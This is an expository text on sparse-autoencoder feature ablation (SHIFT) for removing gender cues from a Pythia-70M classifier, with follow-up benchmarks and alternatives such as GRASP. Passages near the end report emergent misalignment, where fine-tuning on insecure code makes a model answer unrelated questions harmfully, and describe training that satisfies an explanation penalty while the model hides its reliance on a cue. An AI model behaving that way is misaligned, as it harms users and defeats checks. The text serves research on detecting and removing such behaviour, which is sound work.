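A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for each token at every layer. A sparse autoencoder expresses such a vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}$ plus an error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$. Each feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1 and an activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})\geq 0$, which measures how strongly the feature is present in the token.

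The autoencoder learns its directions by minimizing

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

over a large amount of ordinary text. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features at a time. Nobody specifies what the features should be. If one of them turns out to correspond to female pronouns, this is because such a direction helps to describe many activations compactly.

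Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. One was for the token embeddings (the vectors the model starts from), and each layer had three. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, 64 times the length of the activation vector, and was trained on about 2 billion tokens. At the end of a layer, an average token activated between 54 and 108 features, depending on the layer.

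The reconstruction error made up between 1% and 17% of the variance in the activations. Even a small error can matter. For one component in the third layer, the reconstruction captured 99% of the variance, but replacing the real activation with it still lost 12% of the component's contribution to predicting text.

Ablating feature $k$ subtracts $f_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_k$ from the activation of every token, and the later layers run on the result, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes for image models. Ablation leaves the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ unchanged, so if the error contains some of the information about gender, no choice of features at that point in the model can remove it.

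### Estimating the effect of removing one feature

The 19 autoencoders have more than 600,000 features between them, so a person needs a shortlist. The direct way to make one is to ablate a feature, run the classifier again and see how much worse it does. Let $m(x)$ be the classifier's loss on text $x$, which is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. The effect of feature $i$ is

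$$m(x \text{ with } f_i=0)-m(x).$$

A positive effect means that the feature was helping the classifier to get this text right. Measuring it exactly takes a separate run for every feature and every text, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from gradients. If the loss were a straight line in $f_i$, the effect would be

$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}=-f_i\,\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}m\cdot\mathbf{v}_i\big).$$

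A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}m$ at every layer, and each feature then needs only one dot product.

As an invented example, suppose the activation vector has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the classifier gives "nurse" the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z=1.5x_1-0.5x_2$ plus a constant. A feature for the word "she" has the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and an activation of 3. It contributes $(1.8,\,2.4)$ to the activation vector and therefore $2.7-1.2=1.5$ to $z$. If everything else contributes 0.5, then $z=2$.

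| | $z$ | Probability of "nurse" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| Without the feature | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 |

For a biography of a nurse, the true effect is $0.474-0.127=0.347$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)=-0.119$, so its derivative with respect to $f_i$ is $-0.119\times0.5=-0.060$. The estimate is therefore $3\times0.060=0.18$, about half the true effect. The classifier is already confident, so weakening the feature slightly hardly changes the loss, but removing it does. The input gradients in the last section failed for a similar reason.

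The remedy is to take the gradient at several strengths of the feature and average. In the form that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the estimate for a feature with activation $a$ is

$$-\,a\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=0}^{9}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{f_i=ja/10}.$$

In the example, the averaged estimate is 0.367, about 6% too high. It takes more computation because it needs ten gradients and must handle the layers one after another. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with the exact effects on 30 sentences from a grammar task. The single-gradient estimate was mostly accurate but too low in the early layers, where averaging clearly helped, so they used the averaged version.

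Both estimates measure the effect of one feature at a time, so they can miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1 and a later layer responds to $\min(f_1+f_2,\,1)$. Removing either one changes nothing, while removing both reduces the response from 1 to 0. Each feature alone has an effect of zero, so neither would make the shortlist. Some duplication of this kind seems likely, since a biography usually reveals a person's gender several times.

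### From shortlist to edited classifier

SHIFT starts from a trained classifier and the data it learned from. For each feature, the software adds up the estimated effects over all the tokens in each text, averages these totals over the texts, and keeps the feature if the average exceeds a threshold. Marks and colleagues call the result a circuit because they also estimate how the features influence one another, but SHIFT uses only the list of features.

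A person then inspects every feature on the list and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The software sets the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the classifier runs. Since this can also disturb the core signal, an optional last step trains the edited classifier further on the same data.

None of these steps needs disambiguating data. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps helped mainly people who already suspected the spurious cue. In SHIFT, the person sees the candidate features first and only has to recognize that one of them is irrelevant to the task, so in principle the method can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of.

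### What the judge reads

For each feature, the judge sees the tokens that activate it most strongly, some passages containing those tokens, and the tokens whose probability changes most when the language model runs without the feature. The passages come from The Pile, a large public collection of text, not from the classification task's data.

One feature in the fourth layer was active on words about women in biographies of women, and it raised the probability of "husband" and "née". Marks and colleagues judged it irrelevant to a person's profession and ablated it. They kept a feature in the third layer that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), since those words indicate a profession. The list of tokens a feature affects can show what it represents when the passages that activate it don't make this clear. For example, another feature had no obvious pattern in the texts that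 activated it, but it raised the probability of words such as "himself" and "beard".

Marks and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers from an online community interested in AI safety to rate how interpretable features are from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on their biography classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random features. The difference may be largely due to the cue, since gendered words are very easy to recognize.

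A high rating means a person found a clear meaning in the feature, but that meaning may be wrong. The raters tended to describe features by topic, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A judge who makes the same mistake could keep a feature that carries the cue or ablate one that the task requires.

One reader of *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, the post in which Marks discusses SHIFT, objected that The Pile indirectly supplies disambiguating examples. It surely contains texts about female professors and male nurses, and a judge who reads them can tell whether a feature tracks gender or profession. These texts aren't labeled for the task, but they give the judge information that the classifier didn't have.

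Marks replied that he strongly expected the judgements to be about the same if the judge read only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The judge would still notice that a feature is active on female pronouns. She could not rule out that it responds to "she" only when the word refers to a nurse, but Marks thought this hypothesis rather crazy. He accepted that such hypotheses could be harder to rule out with larger models and subtler behaviour. His argument seems right for pronouns, but a judge could reasonably be unsure about a feature that is active on, say, descriptions of caring for patients, because in the training biographies these would all describe women.

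### Male professors and female nurses

The experiment uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. It records each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Two of the four groups, female professors and male nurses, were empty, as in the second skin-lesion set.

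The classifier averages the activations at the end of Pythia-70M's fifth layer over all the tokens of a biography and applies logistic regression to the result. Training fits the weights of this last step, called a linear probe, and leaves the language model unchanged. Marks and colleagues tuned the training settings to get a strong starting classifier, not to suit SHIFT.

The shortlist contained 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of these responded to gendered pronouns or names. The 12 they kept included the feature for nursing and one for passages about science and academia.

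The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. Gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. A perfect classifier of professions scores 50% on it.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
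| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. Ablating the 55 features raised its accuracy on professions by 26.6 points and its worst-group accuracy by 51.6 points, without further training. With retraining, it matched the average accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, but its worst-group accuracy was about 3 points lower.

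Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also show how accuracy depends on the cue. If $P$ is the profession accuracy and $G$ the gender accuracy, then

$$\text{accuracy on male professors and female nurses}=P+G-50,$$

$$\text{accuracy on female professors and male nurses}=P-G+50.$$

For the original classifier, these are 99.3% and 24.5%. After the ablation they are 92.5% and 84.5%, and after retraining 95.1% and 91.1%. The gap shrank from about 75 points to 8 and then to 4. Marks and colleagues describe the dependence on gender as nearly gone, which fits these figures. But the figures compare biographies of different people, and a stricter test of reliance would change only the pronouns and names within a biography.

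The *concept bottleneck* comparison relies on a human judgement that takes much less effort. Marks and colleagues listed 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and took the language model's activation vector for each. They then represented each biography by its similarity to each of these vectors and trained a probe on those 20 numbers alone. This probe achieved most of the improvement that SHIFT achieved before retraining, without autoencoders or inspection of features. The gap between the two pairs of groups was still about 20 points, perhaps because the vector for a word like "nurse" carries some information about gender.

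### What retraining restores

Gender alone was enough to classify every training biography correctly, so the probe's original training did little to make it weigh the evidence about professions well. Ablating the gender features did not change the probe's weights. Retraining fits new weights to the edited activations, where the probe has to rely more on the evidence about professions. This explains why the largest gain, from 84.5% to 91.1%, came on female professors and male nurses, although the training data still contained neither.

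In this step, training can pick up gender again if the ablation leaves usable information about it in other features or in the error, because gender still predicts the label perfectly in the training data. Here, gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0%, so this apparently did not happen much.

The result depends on Marks and colleagues having retrained only the probe, which can reweight the activations it receives but can't change them. If the whole language model were retrained on the same biographies, it could build new features for gender from the pronouns, and ablating the old ones would not prevent this. The description of SHIFT permits further training of the classifier in general, but the experiment is evidence only for retraining the probe.

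### Why not neurons

Marks and colleagues also tried judging the model's own neurons, the single entries of its activation vectors, which would have avoided the work of training 19 autoencoders. They gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons on the shortlist. One was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. A person can't tell from this pattern whether the neuron helps to detect gender or profession. The raters gave the 30 most influential neurons an average score of 36.0, less than half the score of the corresponding features.

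The *neuron skyline* in the table uses labels, rather than a person's judgment, to choose what to ablate. It picks the 55 neurons that contribute most to detecting gender on the balanced data and sets each to its average value. The skyline's worst-group accuracy was only 41.5%, even though it uses the information that SHIFT has to do without.

The usual explanation is that single neurons mix gender with other information, so no choice of neurons removes one without the other. This is plausible, but 55 neurons may also have been too few. In a separate experiment on grammar, fewer than 100 features (together with the error terms, which complicate the comparison) accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating several hundred neurons would have been a fairer test.

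The *feature skyline* does the same with features, ablating the 55 of the 67 that contribute most to detecting gender on the balanced data. Its profession accuracy was the same as SHIFT's, so on this measure the human judgements were as good a guide as gender labels. Its reported worst-group accuracy, 62.9% against SHIFT's 76.0%, is inconsistent with the other two figures in that row, which imply that with four equal groups no group can be below about 68%. Either the worst-group figure comes from a different sample of biographies or it is a mistake, so it is not evidence that the judgements were better than the labels.

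### An unusually easy cue

These results come from one small model and one cue. The version of the paper published in 2025 adds a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and later work such as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a language model as the judge. In the original 2024 experiment, the people who inspected the features had also designed the test and knew that gender was the cue. Their 55 judgements show that a person can recognize gender features when she expects them. SHIFT should be most useful when the person hasn't thought of the cue beforehand, but the experiment didn't test whether such a person would flag the same features.

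Gender is also very conspicuous in these texts. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, quotes a nurse's biography that uses "she" or "her" five times and calls her a mother of two. The critique reports results for an ordinary probe trained after simply deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies. On activations from an early layer, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, its accuracy was 86.5%.

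So deleting a list of words, a simple kind of mask, would have been enough here, without an autoencoder. Writing the list requires knowing the cue, whereas using SHIFT in principle does not. But if SHIFT worked mainly because its features amounted to a list of gendered words, it might fail wherever deleting words fails, for instance when the cue is a writing style.

Marks regards the judging in this experiment as trivial and expects it to fail in harder cases. His example is a classifier that should recognize true statements but has learned to recognize statements that intelligent people believe. It might have a latent feature for "true" or one for "true according to intelligent people". The two features would be active on the same statements whenever people can check the statements reliably. A judge who reads the texts that activate each feature would see the same kind of text for both,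 and so could not tell which to ablate.

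## How well feature ablation holds up with other models, dictionaries and judges

The original SHIFT experiment used one small language model, one obvious cue, and judges who had designed the test. Repeating it on other models and autoencoders (also called dictionaries) required an automated version, which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* provided in 2024. That version was built to compare autoencoders, not to repair classifiers, which limits what a designer can learn from its results.

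### The SHIFT score

The benchmark trains a classifier on data in which the cue predicts the label perfectly, ablates a set of latent features, and measures accuracy on balanced data. The score is

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means that the ablation did not help, and 1 means that it helped as much as balanced data would have.

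The profession accuracies that Marks and colleagues reported give

$$\frac{88.5-61.9}{93.0-61.9}=0.86 .$$

By the same formula, their concept bottleneck scores 0.69 and the ablation of 55 neurons scores 0.44.

The score uses average accuracy, so it can hide low accuracy on one group. SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 91.9% after training on balanced data. The score is also more sensitive to measurement error when balanced data improves accuracy less. If the improvement were 5 points instead of 31, a one-point error in the accuracy measured after ablation would change the score by 0.2.

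### Choosing features with labels for the cue

In SHIFT, a person decides which features to ablate. The fastest version of the benchmark replaces that person with a second probe, which learns to predict the cue. The software then ablates the features that contribute most to this probe. For feature $a$ with direction $\mathbf{d}_a$, and a probe with weights $\mathbf{P}$, the contribution is

$$I=(\mathbf{d}_a\cdot\mathbf{P})(\bar a_{\text{pos}}-\bar a_{\text{neg}}),$$

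where $\bar a_{\text{pos}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neg}}$ are the feature's average activations on texts with and without the cue.

For example, take the invented feature for "she" from the last section, with direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and suppose the gender probe has weights $(1.5,\,-0.5)$. Their dot product is 0.5. If the feature's average activation is 3 in biographies of women and 0.2 in biographies of men, its contribution is $0.5\times2.8=1.4$. A feature for commas could have the same dot product, but it would be about equally active in both sets, so its contribution would be near zero.

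This selection needs both gender labels and disambiguating data, and SHIFT was meant to work without either. A high score therefore shows that the autoencoder represents the cue in features one can remove without losing the core signal, but not that a person would have picked those features.

A designer who has labels for the cue has other options, such as reweighting the groups or using LEACE, which directly erases a labelled concept from a model's activations. The benchmark's developers say they were not trying to improve on such methods.

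### A language model as judge

A slower version of the benchmark is closer to the original. It shortlists the features that contribute most to the biased classifier, and a language model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helps decide which to ablate. For each feature, the judge receives the five passages that activate it most, drawn from 10,000 web texts, and the five tokens whose probability the feature raises most. The judge then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept on a list. It often gave 0 to related features, so the developers counted even a rating of 1 as related.

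The developers compared the judge's ratings with their own on 60 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, these values correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of the examples. The developers had adjusted the prompt after looking at disagreements, so agreement on new features could well be lower.

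The prompt also names the concepts, including gender, so the judge knows the cue beforehand, as the people in the original experiment did.

Across autoencoders, the scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81. The developers take this as support for leaving out the judge, which is fair if the aim is to rank autoencoders. The correlation is weaker evidence about the judge, because approving every feature would also produce a high correlation if nearly all the shortlisted features were the right ones to ablate.

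### A larger model, with the roles reversed

The benchmark covers Pythia-70M, the model from the original experiment, and Gemma-2-2B, which is roughly thirty times larger. The table shows percent accuracy on balanced data before and after ablation. Each "after" figure comes from the best autoencoder tested, so a typical autoencoder would do worse.

| Model and professions | Profession, before | Profession, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
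|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 72 | 91 | 77 | 52 |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 63 | 88 | 86 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | 86 | 65 | 64 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | 80 | 55 | 69 | 94 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied mostly on profession, although gender predicted the labels just as well. Because there was little reliance on gender to remove, the researchers ablated the profession features instead and measured how much better the probe became at recognizing gender. The large improvements show that the two signals are separable in the larger model as well. But they don't measure how well ablation removes reliance on gender, which is what a designer would want to do.

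Even this much reliance on gender depended on the batch size. When the researchers trained the Gemma probe with large batches, its gender accuracy was below 55%, so it barely used gender even without correction. They used smaller batches so that the probe would learn both signals.

### Which autoencoders remove the cue

On Pythia-70M, the benchmark's developers also varied where they edited the model. Accuracy on professions was 59% without ablation. Ablating features from 16 autoencoders of the original kind, at the token embeddings and in the first five layers, raised it to 88%. Using only the autoencoder at the embeddings raised it to 86%.

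At that point the model has not yet combined a word with its context, so features there can only respond to single tokens. Removing such features achieved 27 of the 29 points, which strongly supports the criticism that SHIFT worked on these biographies mainly by deleting gendered words. A single TopK autoencoder, a newer type that allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each token, reached 90% at a later layer.

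*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included the score as one of its eight measures, under the name *spurious correlation removal* (SCR). It tested more than 200 autoencoders and mainly reported results for ablating 20 features. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features from general to specific, had the best SCR scores, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than others. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) likewise found that autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's predictions did so about as well as ordinary ones but had notably lower SCR scores. Accurate reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to how easily a cue can be ablated.

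The text used to train the autoencoders also matters. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used five biographies as search queries to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from The Pile, then trained the autoencoders further on that text. When they used these specialized autoencoders in SHIFT on Pythia-70M, worst-group accuracy rose by 12.5%. However, they used gender labels to choose which features to ablate, and they chose how many to ablate, from 1 to 200, by accuracy on professions in a development set. The gain shows that specialized text can help an autoencoder separate a cue, but not that people find the resulting features easier to judge.

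*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines eight autoencoders in two ways. In bagging, the eight differ only in their random starting weights, while in boosting, each one learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. The table compares their SHIFT scores with those of a single large autoencoder with the same total number of features. In each case, the software ablated the 20 features most related to gender.

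| Professions | Single large autoencoder | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect or journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon or psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney or teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Boosting did best for all four pairs, though its confidence intervals overlapped with the single autoencoder's in every case. The scores are also tiny. A score of 0.066 would be an improvement of only 2 points on the 31-point gap in the original experiment. The language model was again Pythia-70M, so the scores are probably lower than 0.86 because only 20 features were ablated at one layer, and perhaps also because of the autoencoders themselves.

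Bagging likely did badly because the eight autoencoders learned similar gender features. If more than 20 features carry the same information, ablating 20 of them leaves the others in place.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) changes how a single autoencoder learns. Each feature has one vector that detects it in an activation and another, its direction, that adds it to the reconstruction. Aligned training forces the dot product of the two to equal 1, which nearly eliminates features that never become active. It improved SCR on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training scored slightly higher with up to about 110 active features per token, and aligned training scored higher above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective, but on Gemma-2-2B it helped when more features were active, which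 makes the autoencoder less selective. Earlier work found the most interpretable features when between 20 and 200 were active, so the benefit on Gemma-2-2B falls partly outside the range that suits human judges.

### Whether the score can rank autoencoders

These comparisons assume that a better autoencoder gets a higher score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested this assumption in several ways and concluded that nobody should use SCR to evaluate autoencoders.

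The first test evaluated one Gemma-2-2B autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The average score was 0.174 with 10 features ablated and 0.351 with 500. Given the spread between runs, two autoencoders that are each evaluated once must differ by at least 0.031 with 10 features ablated, or 0.086 with 500, for the difference to be reliable.

The other results give more reason to doubt the SCR score. Chanin evaluated four autoencoders repeatedly while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 ablated features, the scores fell during training, so less-trained autoencoders scored higher than more-trained ones. With 10 ablated features, the scores fell for two of the four, at rates that add up to losses of about 0.10 and 0.05 over the whole run. Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which made their true quality measurable.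 With many features ablated, better autoencoders tended to get lower SCR scores.

The 2024 study found the opposite trend, with SHIFT scores rising on average during training. It used a different layer, other types of autoencoder and, in the main results, the language-model judge. The judge may matter because, without it, a randomly initialized autoencoder did fairly well on a related measure. The researchers attributed this to the autoencoder having roughly 9,000 features active at once. Ablating hundreds of such features can remove a lot of information without isolating any concept.

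Chanin's findings cast doubt on small differences between dictionaries, including most of those above, but not on a direct measurement of one classifier. The Pythia-70M probe whose accuracy on professions rose from 72% to 91% did improve at the task, regardless of what that implies about the autoencoder.

### Simpler methods

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several tasks in their own benchmark, and Chanin notes recent evidence that autoencoders do worse than methods trained with labels. At least part of this weakness must lie in the autoencoders, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that probes on autoencoder features also did poorly on artificial data whose activations are sums of clean directions by construction. The language models may also contribute, since nobody knows whether their activations are such sums.

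For removing a cue, simple alternatives have so far been hard to beat, as the deletion of gendered words showed in the last section.

Another comparison concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) ablated unwanted directions during fine-tuning, which they found with either an autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), a method that picks out the directions along which the activations vary most. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and it scored 93.9% on the coding task. With the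 autoencoder, 2.4% were misaligned and the coding score was 87.3%. With PCA, the figures were 0.5% and 84.8%. PCA removed more of the unwanted behaviour, but the autoencoder preserved slightly more of the coding performance, so neither is clearly better.

Unlike most of these alternatives, autoencoders give a list of candidates to someone who doesn't yet know the cue. The benchmarks don't test this advantage, since they supply the cue through labels or a prompt.

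### Whether another autoencoder would contain the same feature

A person who judges a latent feature irrelevant assumes that it belongs to the model and isn't an accident of how the autoencoder trained. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this assumption on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each layer studied, it compares five autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. It matches the features of every two autoencoders so that the paired directions agree as closely as possible, and then ablates a feature and its match separately. If the ablations change the model's output by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the error is

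$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta_2-\delta_1\|^2}{\sum\|\delta_1\|^2},$$

with both sums running over the test images. The removal carries over if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half the size just passes, as does one of equal size whose direction differs by about 29 degrees.

| Model and layer | Features per autoencoder | Matched pairs that carry over | Features that carry over to all four other seeds |
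|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

Almost no pairs passed in the control experiments, which used random directions, artificial training data or shuffled matches, so the successes aren't due to a lenient threshold. Dictionary size seems to matter, since 41% of pairs passed in an earlier run on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, compared with 70% for half as many features. Gadgil and colleagues also found that the features of a single very large autoencoder recurred much less from run to run than those of their ensembles.

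Few of the failures to carry over occur because the second autoencoder has split a feature into several. When the test allowed any weighted sum of the second autoencoder's features to replace the original feature, the number of passing pairs at layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345 of 2,560.

A judge's verdict on a feature applies only to that feature in one trained autoencoder. Suppose two teams train autoencoders on the same layer, and each team's judge finds a feature that seems to respond to grassy backgrounds. The judges read similar images and reach the same verdict, yet ablating the two features may change the classifier in different ways. This can happen even when the features have similar directions. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs that matched closely in both of a feature's vectors still failed to match in their effects. Designers therefore need to measure what removing the feature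 does.

Still, SHIFT ablates dozens of features together, so a judge might be able to remove all the information about gender even if two autoencoders divide it differently among their features. The study cites earlier work in which groups of features spanned similar spaces across seeds even though the individual features differed. But the study did not remove any cues itself, and its attempt to check whether matched features keep their meaning failed because fewer than one in ten of them could be named from object annotations. Repeating the whole SHIFT procedure, including the judging, with autoencoders from several seeds would help settle the question.

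### Finding the direction in the weight change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a correction that needs no autoencoder. Their method, GRASP, looks for the unwanted direction in the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It applies to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix as it is and learns a small change $\Delta W$ to add to it. Like any matrix, this change is a sum of simple parts,

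$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots,$$

where each part reads the direction $v_i$ from the layer's input and writes the direction $u_i$ to its output.

GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and keeps only $u_1$ and $v_1$, the directions of the largest part, for each matrix. It then starts again from the original model. At every step it replaces the gradient $g$ by

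$$g-(u_1^{\top}g\,v_1)\,u_1v_1^{\top},$$

so the new fine-tuning can hardly change the weights along that part. An ablation would also delete what the original model had already learned to represent there, which may be useful for the task. GRASP leaves it alone.

The method rests on three assumptions about how the training examples push on the weights. The unwanted factor must push in the same direction in every example. The task must be varied, so that its effect spreads over many directions. And the unwanted factor must have a much stronger effect than the task, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect when the original model would find the link between the two surprising. If $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$ are the true unwanted directions, they prove that

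$$|u_1\cdot\tilde u|\;|v_1\cdot\tilde v|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2}{\sqrt r}\cdot\frac{t}{s}-\text{noise},$$

where $t$ is the size of the task's average effect, $s$ that of the unwanted factor, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. The noise term shrinks as the dataset grows. If the unwanted factor is ten times as strong as the task and the task spreads over four directions, the right-hand side is 0.9, so the match is close. If the two are equally strong, it is 0 and guarantees nothing.

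Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a safeguard, because the theorem does not apply when its assumptions fail. But the algorithm removes the largest part of the weight change whether or not the assumptions hold. With a simple task, such as telling professors from nurses, that part could easily encode the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions and deciding whether they are worth removing, which again requires human judgement.

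In the insecure-code experiment, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to 0.0% and kept a task score of 92.3%, better on both measures than either kind of ablation. It also reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% in a small chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

The third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of it leaned politically to the right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP limited the rise to 0.397. GRASP also produced better financial answers than ordinary fine-tuning (0.99 against 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 5), but the model had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning. Both methods made the model worse at the intended task, so this experiment can't show that GRASP preserves what a model learns.

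### Concepts as masks

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses concepts in the input image to guide the training of vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. It fine-tunes them so that their relevance maps match the regions showing particular object parts, such as a bird's wings or long beak, and give less weight to the background. This improved robustness on five benchmarks whose images differ from the training data, and masks of parts worked better than masks of whole objects. Masks of parts could also exclude a cue on the object itself, such as a ring on a bird's leg. They would not exclude a colour cast over the beak, because they only mark locations.

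## Telling removed reliance from hidden reliance

Designers add an explanation penalty to reduce reliance on a cue, but the training loss never measures that reliance. Let $f$ be the model, and let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be two inputs that differ only in the cue. The designers want

$$R=|f(x^+)-f(x^-)|$$

to be close to zero. Training can lower the penalty by reducing $R$, or by changing the attribution and leaving every decision as it was.

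Input gradients can fail to show that a model still relies on a cue because they describe the model only close to the training images, as the cubic curve showed. Other attributions describe only part of the model's computation, so the use of the cue can move to a part they leave out.

### How a lower layer can keep the cue

Take an invented classifier for reviews that consist of one word, "lovely" or "dull", and one punctuation mark. In training, every positive review is "lovely!" and every negative one is "dull?". Let $s$ be $+1$ for "lovely" and $-1$ for "dull", and let $c$ be $+1$ for "!" and $-1$ for "?". The model has two layers. The lower one passes both values on unchanged, and the top one averages them with attention weights of 0.25 on the word and 0.75 on the mark:

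$$z=4\,(0.25\,s+0.75\,c),\qquad p(\text{positive})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 on both training reviews, mostly because of the punctuation.

Now someone marks the punctuation as irrelevant, and a penalty pushes the top layer's attention to it towards zero. Training could arrive at the intended solution, $z=4s$. It could also change the lower layer so that the word's position holds the mixture $0.25s+0.75c$, while the top layer attends only to that position. In that case, $z$ is the same as before for every possible review. Both solutions have zero penalty and give the correct labels a probability of 0.98, so the loss doesn't favour either one.

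Top-layer attention is misleading here because it scores positions, and by the top layer a position also holds information from other words. *Attention rollout* combines the attention weights of all the layers. In the invented model, it multiplies the top layer's weight of 1 by the lower layer's 0.75, so it still attributes 0.75 of the output to the punctuation. Attributions are called *local* if they examine a single layer and *global* if they cover the whole model.

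### Guided attention in sentiment classifiers

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) looked for this kind of hiding in a real language model, BigBird-RoBERTa. They trained it to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, using human rationales. The penalty guided one of three attributions: top-layer attention, attention rollout, or the input gradient multiplied by the input. They then computed other attributions that the penalty had not guided, including ALTI and DecompX, two global methods that trace how each word contributes through the layers.

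The table shows how well each attribution agreed with the rationales, averaged over 15 random seeds. The score is the probability, in percent, that the attribution ranks a random highlighted word above a random unhighlighted word, so guessing gives 50. The constrained versions are explained below.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
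| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
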